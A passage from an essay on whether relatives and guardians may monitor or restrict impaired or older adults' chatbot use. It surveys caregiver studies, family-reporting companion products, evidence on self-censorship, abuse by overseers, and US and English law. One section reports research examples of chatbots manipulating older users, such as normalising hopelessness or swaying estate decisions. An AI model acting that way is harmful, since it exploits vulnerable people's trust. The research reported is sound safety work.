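The study can't show whether severely impaired people felt resentment, because the researchers didn't interview any of them. The researchers also removed or reworded caregivers' claims about what patients felt, keeping to what the caregivers could observe. This was sensible, since a son doesn't know what his mother feels about an app. But it means that a severely impaired person's resentment could appear in the study only if it showed in their behaviour and a caregiver recognised it.

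One relative said of a 67-year-old woman that she "just does whatever she's told" and showed no sign of finding it troublesome. The woman may have been content, but she may also have been unable to imagine an alternative, or have learned that arguing didn't help. Her compliance doesn't show that she consented, because consent would require her to understand what she was agreeing to and be able to refuse it.

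There are other explanations too. People with severe impairment used AI less often and for simpler things, such as checking reminders. Other people also did the tiring steps for them. Caregivers pressed the buttons, and doctors checked the advice before passing it on.

The best evidence of real acceptance comes from a 69-year-old man with moderate impairment. He said the limited information would have made him quite angry before his illness, but that it was now "just right for me". No caregiver could have made that comparison for him. His answer also complicates the advice to ask people early, because at the mild stage he might have refused something that later suited him. Families should probably ask more than once, and watch how the person behaves when they can no longer answer. For example, a woman who puts the tablet down whenever it starts asking questions may be objecting to it.

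Meng and colleagues suggest that software could adjust its oversight over time, for instance by relaxing it for users who show sound judgment in minor decisions. It could also check for signs of confusion, such as slow replies. This might have spared the man with the reminder, but people also reply slowly for other reasons, such as being interrupted. Their other suggestion, letting users mark which decisions they consider their own, seems safer as a starting point because it doesn't require software to keep assessing someone's mind.

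The study didn't measure outcomes, so it can't show whether the safeguards prevented any wrong doses or bad payments. It relies on people's memories at one point in time, and doctors screened the patients who took part. Its findings may not apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which don't normally require a relative's approval. One participant's doctor had moved him to a chatbot for people with cognitive impairment because he was chatting to AI so much. He joked that the new one pushed him away. A user who dislikes being pushed away can go back to the old chatbot.

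### Couples who meant to decide together

Research on couples gives a less clinical picture. Most of it predates ChatGPT and covers email, shopping, Facebook and the like, but the problem of supervising a partner is much the same. Mentis, Madjaroff and Massey (2019), in *Upside and Downside Risk in Online Security for Older Adults*, interviewed six American couples in which one partner had mild cognitive impairment, a noticeable decline in memory or thinking short of dementia.

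None of the six caregivers had cut off their partner's internet access. One husband stayed beside his wife when she was online and had cleared most of the icons from her desktop. Another looked at Facebook for his wife, at her request, after she had pressed the wrong button on someone's post. A man with impairment still planned the couple's trips on a booking website, then asked his wife to check everything and pay.

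The trip-planning arrangement seems the best of these, because he kept most of the task and chose to have it checked. The daughter's father could use a chatbot in a similar way, asking it whatever he liked but showing her anything about money or medicine before acting on it. This is close to what the app told the 70-year-old man to do, except that the father would have made the rule himself.

He would need to make it soon. All six couples had a lawyer, a will, a power of attorney and advance directives, but most had no plan for who would manage their online lives. The man who planned the trips would have loved for his daughter to take over eventually, but he was afraid she already had too much to do.

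Mentis, Madjaroff and colleagues (2020), in *The Illusion of Choice in Discussing Cybersecurity Safeguards*, interviewed ten couples. Judging by the participants' ages, jobs and time since diagnosis, these include the original six, so the two studies cover ten couples in total, not sixteen. The caregivers insisted that they consulted their partners about anything important, but the researchers found no online safeguard that a couple had chosen together.

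Usually something had gone wrong and the caregiver wanted to fix it quickly, so this wasn't necessarily hypocrisy. Often the only obvious choices were to wait and see or to stop the activity altogether, which left the couple little to discuss.

Some caregivers worked hard to find a third option. One woman kept buying things by accident on the Kindle she used for puzzles, and her husband spent about six months calling Amazon to make it safe. Blocking purchases also blocked the free puzzles, because the system treated them as purchases with a price of zero. He had to type in a password whenever she wanted one. A caregiver who wants to block one risky use of a chatbot without restricting the rest may face much the same problem.

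Couples use finer choices when they have them. In *Realizing Choice*, McDonald, Larsen and colleagues (2020) watched couples with memory concerns choose from a range of safety settings. The couples tended to pick mutual surveillance for shared assets and freedom for social and personal activities, and they expected to change the settings as their memory declined.

That division is harder to make with a chatbot, because a man may ask about his pension and admit that he is lonely in the same conversation. A caregiver with access to the transcript would see both. An alert limited to large payments would come closer to what these couples wanted.

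Khoo, McDonald and Mentis (2025), in *Negotiating Choice in Online Safeguards for Older Couples with Memory Concerns*, found that couples choosing safeguards worked together but didn't take equal turns, and that their choices often reflected habits much older than the memory problems. They argue that software should support exploration and negotiation rather than focus on equal discussion and explicit agreement. This is probably realistic for couples who trust each other. But a chatbot company can't tell a comfortable old habit from one partner giving in, or from abuse, so explicit agreement still seems necessary before one partner can read the other's chats.

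There is little other research. For *Online safety challenges in dementia and mild cognitive impairment*, Talbot, Lovett and colleagues (2026) screened 2,014 academic articles and found only 13 that qualified for their review. In these studies, caregivers did most of the monitoring, which took a lot of work and mostly happened in response to problems. They also found 14 public guides, but these gave families little help in deciding whether to share login details, one of the first practical questions for a family considering transcript access.

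### Companions that report to the family

Some companion products involve relatives from the start. Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a robot that starts conversations with older people who live alone. The company added a caregiver app in January 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Intuition Robotics launches ElliQ Caregiver Solution for remote home care* (2025). Intuition Robotics says that, with the user's "explicit consent", ElliQ tells their primary contact about changes such as pain or feeling unwell.

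The company told The Robot Report that ElliQ's newer features monitor subtle shifts in sleep, mood and daily activity, and can alert relatives and clinicians to them. ElliQ can also use ordinary conversation, such as talk about a trip to the market, to score how well someone manages everyday tasks. That score can go to long-term care providers or to Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A woman who agreed to have her daughter told about her pain might not expect small talk about shopping to be used to assess her independence.

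The company that makes the robot ElliQ promises in its ethics code to share data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers discussed whether a caregiver who had paid for the robot should have a claim on its data, and decided to give the user control. A caregiver can also suggest a goal, but ElliQ promotes it only if the user agrees.

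The reminder app required the family to approve the user's choice, whereas with ElliQ the family makes suggestions that the user has to approve. ElliQ's approach would probably suit people with mild impairment much better, but it offers less protection as dementia advances because it depends on the user understanding the suggestion.

Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) gives the company more freedom than its ethics code does. The company may disclose health information to relatives, close friends or a designated contact without the user's prior authorisation, provided the information is directly relevant to that person's involvement in the user's care or in paying for it. The company also generally treats anyone with legal authority over the user's health decisions as it would treat the user.

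The wording resembles the privacy notices that American hospitals give patients, so it may be boilerplate that the company rarely relies on. Still, someone who read only the ethics code would get the wrong idea. The company also states in its policy that ElliQ isn't subject to HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, though it says it tries to follow the law's rules.

Users can ask ElliQ to forget details or ask the company to delete their data, according to Fortune (2026). Neither request would change what a relative has already learned from an alert.

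It is hard to know how much the reports help. Robotics 24/7's *Intuition Robotics Launches ElliQ 2.0 Hardware, Software, and App* gives the company's finding that over 80% of users had a relative or caregiver using an earlier version of the app during testing. This suggests families want to be involved, but it doesn't show anyone was safer. Berlinger and colleagues write that long-term datasets on older adults' or caregivers' use of AI tools don't yet exist. Their paper analyses Intuition Robotics' documents rather than its results, and two of the seven authors work for the company, one as its chief executive.

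Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for ElliQ in 2026 anyway. That may be reasonable if loneliness is the main problem. But Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ for isolated older people, not specifically for people with dementia, so good results among isolated older people wouldn't show that it suits those with dementia.

Other services need only a telephone. Cox (2025) tried one called inTouch for 404 Media in *I Tested The AI That Calls Your Elderly Parents*. An AI voice calls a parent to talk about their day, their hobbies and how they are feeling. Whoever set up the account then gets an AI-written summary with a label such as "bad mood" or "neutral mood". Cox's mother said she would feel terrible if her child used it. The founder, Vassili Le Moigne, told Speech Technology (*inTouch Launches AI Conversational Companion*) that he got the idea because he lived too far away to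 call his ageing mother every day.

AloneAssist, a rival, opened to American families in May 2026, according to its maker's description in Aging and Health Technology Watch. It costs $14.99 a month, sends several relatives daily summaries by text and email, and gives them a live web dashboard. The parent needs no app and can use a landline.

This is convenient for someone who can't manage an app, but the parent may have no screen on which to give consent. A woman with memory loss could agree in March to her sons getting a report of every call, then forget by April that they do. The voice could remind her at the start of each call, which would take about five seconds.

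Her sons would also have trouble checking the summary. A "bad mood" could mean she is depressed, or only that she dislikes calls from a machine. It would be safer to treat the label as a reason to ring her than as a substitute for ringing her.

### What could a caregiver notice without reading the chats?

Whether a family needs such reports depends on what it would miss without them. In *GRANDGUARD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify 50 types of risk that chatbots pose to older people, based on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum about elder care, 25 reports of real incidents and six earlier studies. The five categories of risk are mental well-being, money, medicine, privacy and "toxicity", which includes ageist bias, sexual exploitation and manipulation that takes advantage of cognitive decline. The researchers didn't test which of these risks a caregiver can spot, but some are clearly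 easier to spot than others.

Mistakes involving money, medicine or privacy can have signs outside the chat. A daughter who helps with the bills might see an unfamiliar name on a bank statement or find that her father's tablets have run out a week early. A privacy mistake may lead to a run of strange phone calls. She would often learn of these things only after the harm, and she might not connect them with the chatbot. But with her father's agreement, she could set up bank alerts or fill a weekly pill box without reading what he types.

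Manipulation and threats to mental well-being are much harder to notice. Fan and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot that makes hopelessness seem normal and one that influences how someone leaves their estate. A father who is losing hope may just look tired. If a chatbot is slowly turning him against his son, the family may hear nothing until he calls his solicitor. Thongbue Wongbandue's wife saw him packing but didn't know about the chatbot's invitation. These risks tend to arise in the conversations people most want to keep private, so a family can't easily reduce them without intruding.

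A chatbot might detect risks that the family can't, but models vary widely in how safely they respond. When Fan and colleagues gave ten models the same 500 risky prompts, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 10.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The standard was also strict, requiring a reply to point out the risk as well as avoid adding to it. If an older man asked how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, advice to wait for a helper would fail unless it mentioned the danger. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 43.8% of the prompts, but most of these failed only one of the two requirements. The 60-year-old with the reminder, who wanted to chat with AI "like a normal person", might have preferred some of the failed replies.

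Most of the models recognised at least 60% of the risky prompts when the researchers asked about them directly. Existing safety filters caught only 5.7% to 38%, probably because the prompts rarely contain anything alarming in themselves and the danger comes from who is asking. Fan and colleagues then trained one filter, Llama Guard 3, on prompts of this kind, and it classified 96.2% correctly. But half the prompts in their collection were risky, and far fewer would be in everyday use, so a family could get more false alarms than true ones, as with suicide alerts.

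False alarms matter less if the software changes the chatbot's reply instead of alerting a relative. Fan and colleagues built a tool that adds safety advice to a risky prompt before the chatbot answers. It raised the share of safe replies from 39.6% to 91.8% for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The tool's filter can also follow rules that a caregiver writes.

This might suit the daughter well, since she could ask the chatbot to be extra careful about money without seeing any of her father's conversations. He should know about the rule, because otherwise she would be changing the chatbot's answers behind his back. While his impairment is mild, he could help write the rules, including which subjects are off limits to her.

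## What harm can oversight do?

Rules that a father and daughter write together depend on her using them kindly and him not minding that she has them. Some relatives aren't kind, and people may change what they type even when the relative is kind.

### What people stop typing

The closest evidence is about people in South Korea who share paid chatbot accounts, often to save money. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people who shared an account, most often with family, and interviewed 36. Thirty of the 36 admitted looking at other people's chats, some after agreeing not to. One married couple gave opposite answers about whether looking was allowed.

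Interviewees who thought someone might look at their chats wrote more politely, avoided personal subjects or deleted the chats. Some opened separate free accounts for private questions. One was more comfortable sharing with a brother's colleague than with the brother, which suggests that being seen by family can be worse than being seen by a near-stranger.

Reading a relative's chats sometimes helped. One interviewee learned from them that her brother had gastroenteritis and was glad to know. But a mother who read what her child had written after a scolding felt it might have been better not to look.

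The study had a small sample, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and didn't measure how much people held back. The accounts also weren't set up to keep anyone safe. But the study does show what people do when someone they know can read their chats.

Experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect, though the watchers in them are companies and governments. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a news article 19 times over six weeks, and each time randomly varied whether the material mentioned data collection. When it did, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds of feeling comfortable fell by 13% for searching for sensitive information and by 23% for disclosing something personal.

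These effects are small, and people who had read more such articles overall were not consistently less comfortable than those who had read fewer. But a father who knows that his daughter will read tonight's chat has much more reason to be careful than someone who has only read about data collection.

A larger effect appeared after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American government surveillance. In a study summarised in Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell by nearly 30%. Lincoln Daily News reported that visits to comparison articles about government security forces fell much less, and that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5%. A daughter can't prosecute people as a government can, but she can be hurt by what she reads or take away the car keys.

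Relatives may have a stronger effect than companies do, because people seem to confide in chatbots partly to get away from people they know. Participants in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a study of AI health coaching, shared things they wouldn't normally tell others, such as the death of a relative. One felt comfortable because the system was "not an actual person". Users of companion chatbots in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) saw the chatbots as safer in some ways than the people around them, though some still held things back. Letting a relative read the chats would take away much of that safety.

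### When telling someone has consequences

People can hold back on health questionnaires even when researchers promise confidentiality. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) gave questionnaires to 611 British military personnel in Iraq. Every other copy asked for a name, address and service number. Among those who answered anonymously, 4.8% had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1.7% of those who gave their names.

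That is 15 people against 5, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger (odds ratio 3.08, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 8.61). Rates of common mental disorders did not differ significantly, at 22.9% and 18.1%. People who gave their names were also less likely to agree that getting help would be embarrassing or make them look weak, perhaps because they were concealing the same worries that led them to conceal symptoms.

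People with suicidal thoughts have more to fear from being identified. In *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness*, a study of patients who talked to their GP about suicide, many worried that the GP would contact other services or their family without consent. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was reluctant to be honest with a university counsellor because they didn't know the state's reporting laws. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9% of respondents gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts.

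These are people's own explanations, so they don't show how many would have spoken up under a stricter promise, but they do suggest that uncertainty is part of the problem. A chatbot company can reduce that uncertainty by explaining exactly who would learn what, as OpenAI largely does for Trusted Contact. Some people will still object, since the survey respondents at highest risk had almost no preference for escalation.

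Many people also keep suicidal thoughts to themselves when nobody is monitoring them. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts didn't disclose them, and that these people tended to have few social contacts. If alerts helped caregivers reach even some of them, that could justify some self-censorship by monitored users.

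The earlier example of a million enrolled users, in which OpenAI sent about 1,215 correct alerts a week, gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If enrolment made people as guarded as the troops who gave their names, only about 35% of those who would have triggered an alert would still write openly about suicide. OpenAI would then send about 430 correct alerts a week, none of which it would send without the feature. But the people behind the other 785 alerts would have told nobody, including the chatbot, which could have shown them a crisis line.

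The actual loss is probably smaller, because people choose to enrol and can leave. For suicide risk, transcript access seems a much worse tradeoff than alerts, since it gives the person a reason to hold back about everything. Transcripts could reveal a delusion that an alert would miss, but only if the person keeps writing about it.

Self-censorship is also harmful when there is no danger to detect. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) presents a hypothetical case in which Frank, a lonely older man, has a care robot that begins sending reports of his conversations and moods to relatives and healthcare staff. Someone like Frank might stop talking to the robot about anything that mattered to him, which would make it much less of a companion.

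### When the overseer is the danger

Relatives commit most of the elder abuse detected at some hospitals. *Detecting Elder Abuse in an Italian Emergency Department* covers 67 cases over six years. Records identified the abuser in 64 of them, and 60 of those abusers were relatives, including 29 adult children and 23 spouses or partners. The figures come from one hospital and probably understate abuse by strangers, because a pensioner who loses money to a telephone scam doesn't usually go to an emergency department.

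Having paid staff oversee chatbot use instead of relatives wouldn't remove the risk of abuse. In *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment*, 26 of 37 people who provided care to older adults named relatives as common abusers, but 17 had seen other care providers mistreat someone.

This doesn't mean that most relatives are abusive. *Unmasking Elder Abuse* cites a Spanish study in which 4.6% of people caring for a dependent older person admitted mistreating that person during the year, and 5.7% did when the older person was highly dependent. Only 1.5% of dependent older people said they had been victims, so asking them whether they feel safe would probably miss many cases.

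If 100,000 caregivers like these could read an older relative's chats, about 4,600 of them would be people who admit to having mistreated that relative in the past year. The number who actually did so is presumably higher, since some people won't admit it. Most of the others may be people the older person would want around.

Little is known about how often court-appointed guardians abuse their position, in the US partly because courts keep incomplete records. A guardian may control an adult's money, home and medical appointments, which leaves the adult with few people to complain to. If a woman told a chatbot that her guardian was stealing from her, a guardian with access to her transcripts might be the first person to read it.

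Younger adults can face a similar danger from a partner who uses coercive control, a pattern of behaviour such as monitoring, isolation and threats that one person uses to dominate another. D'Rosario (2025), in *AI's Next Safety Test*, warns that chatbots can expose victims because anyone sharing the device may find their questions in saved chats, but doesn't estimate how often this happens. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which survivors of partner abuse set up secret accounts, and one said her ex-husband had logged into her Google account to track her location.

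Suppose a husband who checks his wife's phone every evening uses it to enter himself as her trusted contact in ChatGPT, ticks the consent box and accepts the invitation on his own phone. OpenAI lists no step for checking who is using her phone. Its advice on choosing a contact covers trust and availability, but not controlling partners.

An abusive man might secretly make himself his partner's contact for ChatGPT's safety alerts. He would get no alert if she asked ChatGPT how to find a refuge, but he might get one if she wrote that she wanted to die. He could use it to convince her family that she is unstable, or in a dispute over custody of their children. ChatGPT would warn her before alerting him, and she might only then discover that he is her contact. If she removed him, OpenAI would tell him.

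The danger is greater if she stays logged in on a tablet they share. He can read her questions about leaving, her plans and perhaps the name of the friend she hopes to stay with. Limiting what trusted-contact alerts contain does not protect her here, because he can read her chats without that feature.

D'Rosario proposes a quick-exit button, similar to those on many domestic violence websites, that would open a neutral page such as a weather forecast and erase the session. D'Rosario also says that chatbots offer no way to opt out of saving sensitive conversations, but some of Song and colleagues' interviewees used temporary chats for that purpose. Temporary chats help only if the user knows about them before she starts typing. When a user first mentions leaving a violent partner, ChatGPT could ask whether anyone else uses the device and offer to continue in a temporary chat.

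Even that wouldn't protect her if he noticed her history was suddenly empty or had installed software that recorded the screen. A friend's phone would probably be safer than any setting on the tablet.

Content-free alerts seem to help good families far more than they help a man who controls his wife's phone, because he already has most of what he wants. This reasoning is much less convincing for remote transcript access, which could keep working after she had moved out and taken the phone with her.

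The overseer can also be in danger. *Violence Against Parents by Adult Children* reports prevalence figures from 5.9% to 40% in very different groups of parents. In a Japanese survey, a third of parents whose adult children had schizophrenia had experienced physical violence from them in the past year. A mother in that position may want to stop being a trusted contact without provoking her son. OpenAI makes this fairly easy, because it tells the user only that the contact is unable to take the role at this time, which can happen for different reasons. The wife trying to remove her husband as a contact has no similar protection.

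### The dignity of risk

Oversight can also do harm when everyone means well and nobody minds having their chats read. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the standard term of the time, Robert Perske argued that reasonable risk-taking should be part of daily life for Americans with intellectual disabilities, as it was in Denmark and Sweden. Perske ran an association for disabled children in Omaha and had visited Danish programmes.

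The idea has since spread to other kinds of care. A post on a healthcare ethics blog, *dignity of risk* (2011), gives the examples of a frail woman who may fall in the apartment she loves and a young disabled man who may choke on the meals he enjoys. Moving her out or changing his diet would make them safer but take away something they value.

One argument against close oversight is that being allowed to choose, and sometimes to choose badly, is part of being treated as an adult. Another is that people learn to judge risks by taking some. A woman with an intellectual disability might pay for a companion chatbot, grow bored with it and regret the money, as often happens with subscriptions. Next month she may check the price first. If her mother approves every purchase and reads every chat, she may never get to practice making these decisions herself.

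People can learn from a mistake only if they can recover from it. They can recover from an unwanted subscription or a silly argument with a chatbot, but not from suicide, and perhaps not from sending their life savings to a stranger.

The argument also assumes that people roughly know what they are risking. Thongbue Wongbandue was entitled to take a risky trip to see a friend, but he didn't know that the friend was a chatbot. Showing him proof of this would have respected his choice more than hiding his phone did, if he had been able to understand it.

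Dementia weakens the argument that people should be allowed to make mistakes so they can learn from them, because someone who forgets a mistake may repeat it. It has little effect on the argument from dignity. The people with mild impairment who resented asking their families about small decisions objected to having to ask, not to losing practice at making decisions.

### Parents and children want different things

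Relatives may be poor judges of how much protection someone wants. For *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) interviewed 18 American women who received home-delivered meals and the adult children of ten of them. They described three kinds of monitoring, then asked the women about using them for themselves and the children about using them for their mothers.

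| Technology | Mothers open to it | Adult children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed about a technology, the child favoured it. Three of the children were already considering a camera and thought it wouldn't affect their mother's privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy.

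All ten children thought their mother wouldn't understand the technologies, but every mother could explain them after hearing a description. Seven children didn't think it was important for her to understand fully. Nine were confident they could talk her into monitoring, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted."

The mothers had ordinary reasons for objecting. One didn't want a camera to catch her taking food she wasn't supposed to have. Another opposed sensors partly because they might reveal a relationship, and she said at the end of the interview that she was in love. Many older people would probably mind a daughter reading about their new romance more than about their medication.

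The study was small and the monitoring was hypothetical. It also excluded women who showed signs of cognitive decline, so the children's doubts might be more justified when a parent has dementia. But Berridge and Wetle cite a study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their caregivers that found a similar problem. The caregivers consistently underestimated how much the other person cared about five values, including autonomy, control and safety. Since they underestimated how much the person cared about safety too, they weren't simply assuming that the person valued safety over freedom.

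Adult children have a stake in the decision, since they may find a parent on the floor or have to repay the debts. Next Avenue's *Should Safety Take Priority Over Independence for Older Parents?* describes how disputes over safety and independence can split families in which everyone means well. A daughter can fairly refuse to answer calls at three in the morning or to lend her father money after another scam, but that doesn't entitle her to read his chats if he can decide for himself and says no.

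Persuasion by relatives makes consent harder for a chatbot company to interpret. If nine in ten adult children can talk their mother into being monitored, a ticked consent box shows that she agreed, but not whether she wanted monitoring or was tired of arguing.

### Defences against a bad overseer

*Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge et al., 2022) treats control as an ongoing ability to decide what information others collect about you and who gets it. By that standard, agreeing once during setup is not enough. The table lists some features that would give users more control, or at least reduce the harm.

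| Defence | Chatbots, as of December 2026 | An example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free alerts | ChatGPT has them | Brokers can call a trusted contact without giving them access to the account |
| More than one possible contact | ChatGPT allows only one | Schools and employers often take two emergency contacts |
| Private withdrawal | ChatGPT tells the contact about the removal | Brokers don't have to tell people that a customer has named them |
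| A visible log of who looked | Shared ChatGPT accounts don't seem to have one; Meta shows teenagers the same topic list as their parents | Patients in Estonia can see who has opened their electronic health records |
| Periodic renewal | OpenAI's instructions don't mention it | American regulators encourage brokers to ask about contacts again during account reviews |
| An outside person to complain to | No body dedicated to chatbot oversight seems to exist | The Office of the Public Guardian in England and Wales looks into concerns about deputies and attorneys |

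A second contact would help the wife only if she could choose who gets the alert. If OpenAI alerted both her sister and her husband, she would be no safer from him. She might want to leave him on the list to avoid an argument, but privately tell OpenAI never to alert him. That would mislead him, which seems acceptable when the alternative is to put her in danger.

Letting users remove an overseer privately is harder to get right. OpenAI notifies overseers when they are removed. The notice may prompt a brother to check on a man who is planning suicide, but a controlling husband also learns from it that his wife has removed him.

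Periodic renewal, like the expiry date suggested earlier for family controls, could ease the conflict. OpenAI could send all former contacts the same notice, saying that the link had ended, which can happen for several reasons. The brother would still know to check in. The wife could let the link lapse and say she missed the email. Her husband might not believe her, or might make her renew it while he watched, but she would have a better excuse than she has now.

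A log of which chats a relative had opened would work best on relatives who mostly want to behave well. Song and colleagues found that looking at someone else's chats often left no trace, and that people came to see it as acceptable because they wouldn't get caught. They cite a 2012 study in which people made fewer unnecessary checks on each other when the checks were visible. A daughter who had agreed to read only the chats about money might stick to that if her father could see which ones she had opened.

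A log would be almost useless on the shared tablet, however, because the husband would be using his wife's login and the log would show her reading her own chats. Song and colleagues suggest letting the person who wrote a conversation lock it, even from the account's owner, so that nobody can open it without the writer's consent. This would need separate profiles or a second password, and nobody has tested it. A controlling husband may demand the password.

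An outside person could help with disputes that software can't resolve, such as when a father says his son is bullying him into sharing his chats. OpenAI's support staff could end the son's access, but they would struggle to find out what was happening in the family. A social worker or someone from a public guardian's office could visit the father, speak to him alone and then ask the company to end the son's access. The chatbot could give the father the right number to call when he first mentioned the problem, though preferably not in a chat that the son would read.

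The easiest improvement may be the yearly check suggested earlier on whether a trusted contact is still the right choice, as long as ChatGPT names the contact and asks in private. The wife might then learn, before any alert reaches her husband, that he has added himself as her contact.

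## When may a relative or guardian read or restrict an adult's chats?

What a relative may do depends more on the source of their authority than on their motives. A husband who secretly makes himself his wife's trusted contact may be breaking the law, and so may a daughter who guesses her father's password because she is worried about him. The table gives a rough outline of the law in the United States and in England and Wales.

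| Source of authority | Reading the chats | Restricting the chatbot | Asking the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Usually unlawful without permission, though English law protects some acts done for a person who lacks capacity | Only through things the relative owns or pays for | Expect a refusal |
| The user's consent | As far as the user agreed | As far as the user agreed | The user can download the chats and pass on a copy |
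| Power of attorney | In most US states, only if the document expressly covers the content of communications | Depends on the document and, in England, on the user's capacity | Most US states require companies to answer a valid request |
| Guardianship or deputyship | Only if the court has allowed it | Only if the court has allowed it, with extra limits in some US states | In most US states, a list of communications but not their content |
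| Responsibility for a dead user's estate | In most US states, only if the user consented or a court orders it | The representative can ask to close the account | OpenAI has no clear process |

### With no authority at all

In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse areas they may enter. So a daughter who guesses her father's password is at more legal risk than one who reads his chats after he gave her the password to fix his subscription, though he may feel equally betrayed in either case.

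England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to data, even if this causes no damage. Prosecutors in either country seem unlikely to pursue a frightened relative, but the same laws apply to a controlling husband.

A second American law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, forbids people to break into stored communications and limits what the companies holding them may disclose. But in 2012 the South Carolina Supreme Court held that the Act didn't protect a man's opened emails from his wife's daughter-in-law, who had got into his email by guessing the answers to his security questions. The court reasoned that emails he had already opened were not in "electronic storage" as the Act defines it. Other courts have read the definition more broadly. A chat that the user has already read could raise the same problem.

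Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers chatbot logs. It applies to providers of electronic communication services and providers of remote computing services, according to Lawfare. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that AI companies are at least one of these and that both prompts and replies count as protected content. She points out that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, although only a computer is at the other end. She also cites a Homeland Security warrant for ChatGPT records that relied on the Act, but admits that the agent may have copied a template. A panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

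The main objection is that the Act regulates companies that carry or store people's messages, whereas someone using ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI itself. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that receiving customers' information through its website didn't make the airline JetBlue a communications provider. ChatGPT seems closer to a covered service than an airline, because its service is to process and store what people type. But in 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used people's content for their own business purposes. The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI, which uses many people's chats for training. California's Supreme Court agreed to review the appeals court's decision.

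If the Act applies, a provider generally may not disclose the contents of communications, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains. One exception allows disclosure in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but only to a government body. OpenAI could therefore give a suicidal man's chats to the police but not to his sister, unless he had agreed. For many people in crisis, disclosure to a relative seems more appropriate than disclosure to the police.

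A relative without authority who asks for an adult's chats will probably be refused, whichever side is right. OpenAI won't give parents transcripts of their 13-year-olds' chats. According to Pfefferkorn, it gives American police the content of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent.

A relative without authority has little power to restrict an adult's chatbot use. A daughter, for example, can stop paying for her father's subscription or turn off her own wifi at night. But she has no right to take his phone if he can decide for himself, even if the police probably wouldn't get involved.

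### When the user agrees

The simplest lawful way for the daughter to read her father's chats is for him to show them to her. ChatGPT lets a user share a link to one conversation or download a copy of everything, so he doesn't have to give her his password. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use also forbade users to share their login details.

An adult's consent covers only the chats he agreed to share. If he asks a relative to look at a chat about his pension, she doesn't have permission to read six months of conversations about his marriage. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose chats with the user's consent but doesn't require it to, so OpenAI might refuse to give her the chats even if she has a signed letter from him. He would do better to download them himself.

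Informal consent becomes less reliable as dementia advances, but some powers of attorney stay in force.

### Powers of attorney

Almost every American state has enacted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law from 2015. It applies to people who manage someone else's affairs, including agents under a power of attorney, court-appointed conservators and executors.

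Under the Act, an agent with general authority can normally get a list, or "catalogue", of the user's electronic communications, which shows whom the user communicated with, when, and at what electronic address. The agent can get the content of those communications only if the power of attorney expressly grants authority over it.

This distinction works quite well for email. A list showing that a man wrote to an unfamiliar investment firm 14 times in March could reveal a fraud without exposing what he wrote to an old girlfriend. For a chatbot, the list would be almost useless, because every entry would show the same correspondent. The daughter might learn that her father was awake at three in the morning, but not whether he was discussing his sermons or the neighbours. She would learn more from the titles that ChatGPT gives to conversations, but a title like "Neighbours stealing from shed"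 probably counts as content.

The model law also borrows its definition of content from the federal Stored Communications Act, whose scope lawyers dispute. If a court decided that the act didn't cover chatbot logs, they might count as ordinary digital records, which an agent can get without express permission. The father would then have less privacy in his chats than in his email. He can avoid this uncertainty by stating in the power of attorney whether his daughter may read his chats.

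He might want to let her read only the chats about money, but a company may refuse to release part of an account if separating it would be an undue burden. A limit by date, such as the last 90 days, would be much easier to apply.

An agent who gets access has duties of loyalty and confidentiality and may not impersonate the user. The daughter could read what her father wrote, but she probably couldn't log in and write to the chatbot as him. She should also hesitate before pasting his chats into her own chatbot to ask whether he sounds delusional. McInerney points out in *Privacy, Consent, and Data Security* that an adult child who types in a parent's medical details makes a privacy decision for someone who may never know about it.

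The model law covers access to accounts but doesn't give an agent power to take a chatbot away. A financial power of attorney would normally let the daughter cancel a subscription, but her father could overrule her while he still had capacity. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare can cover everyday matters such as how he spends his time, but she could use it only once he lacked capacity to make the particular decision.

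### Guardians in the United States

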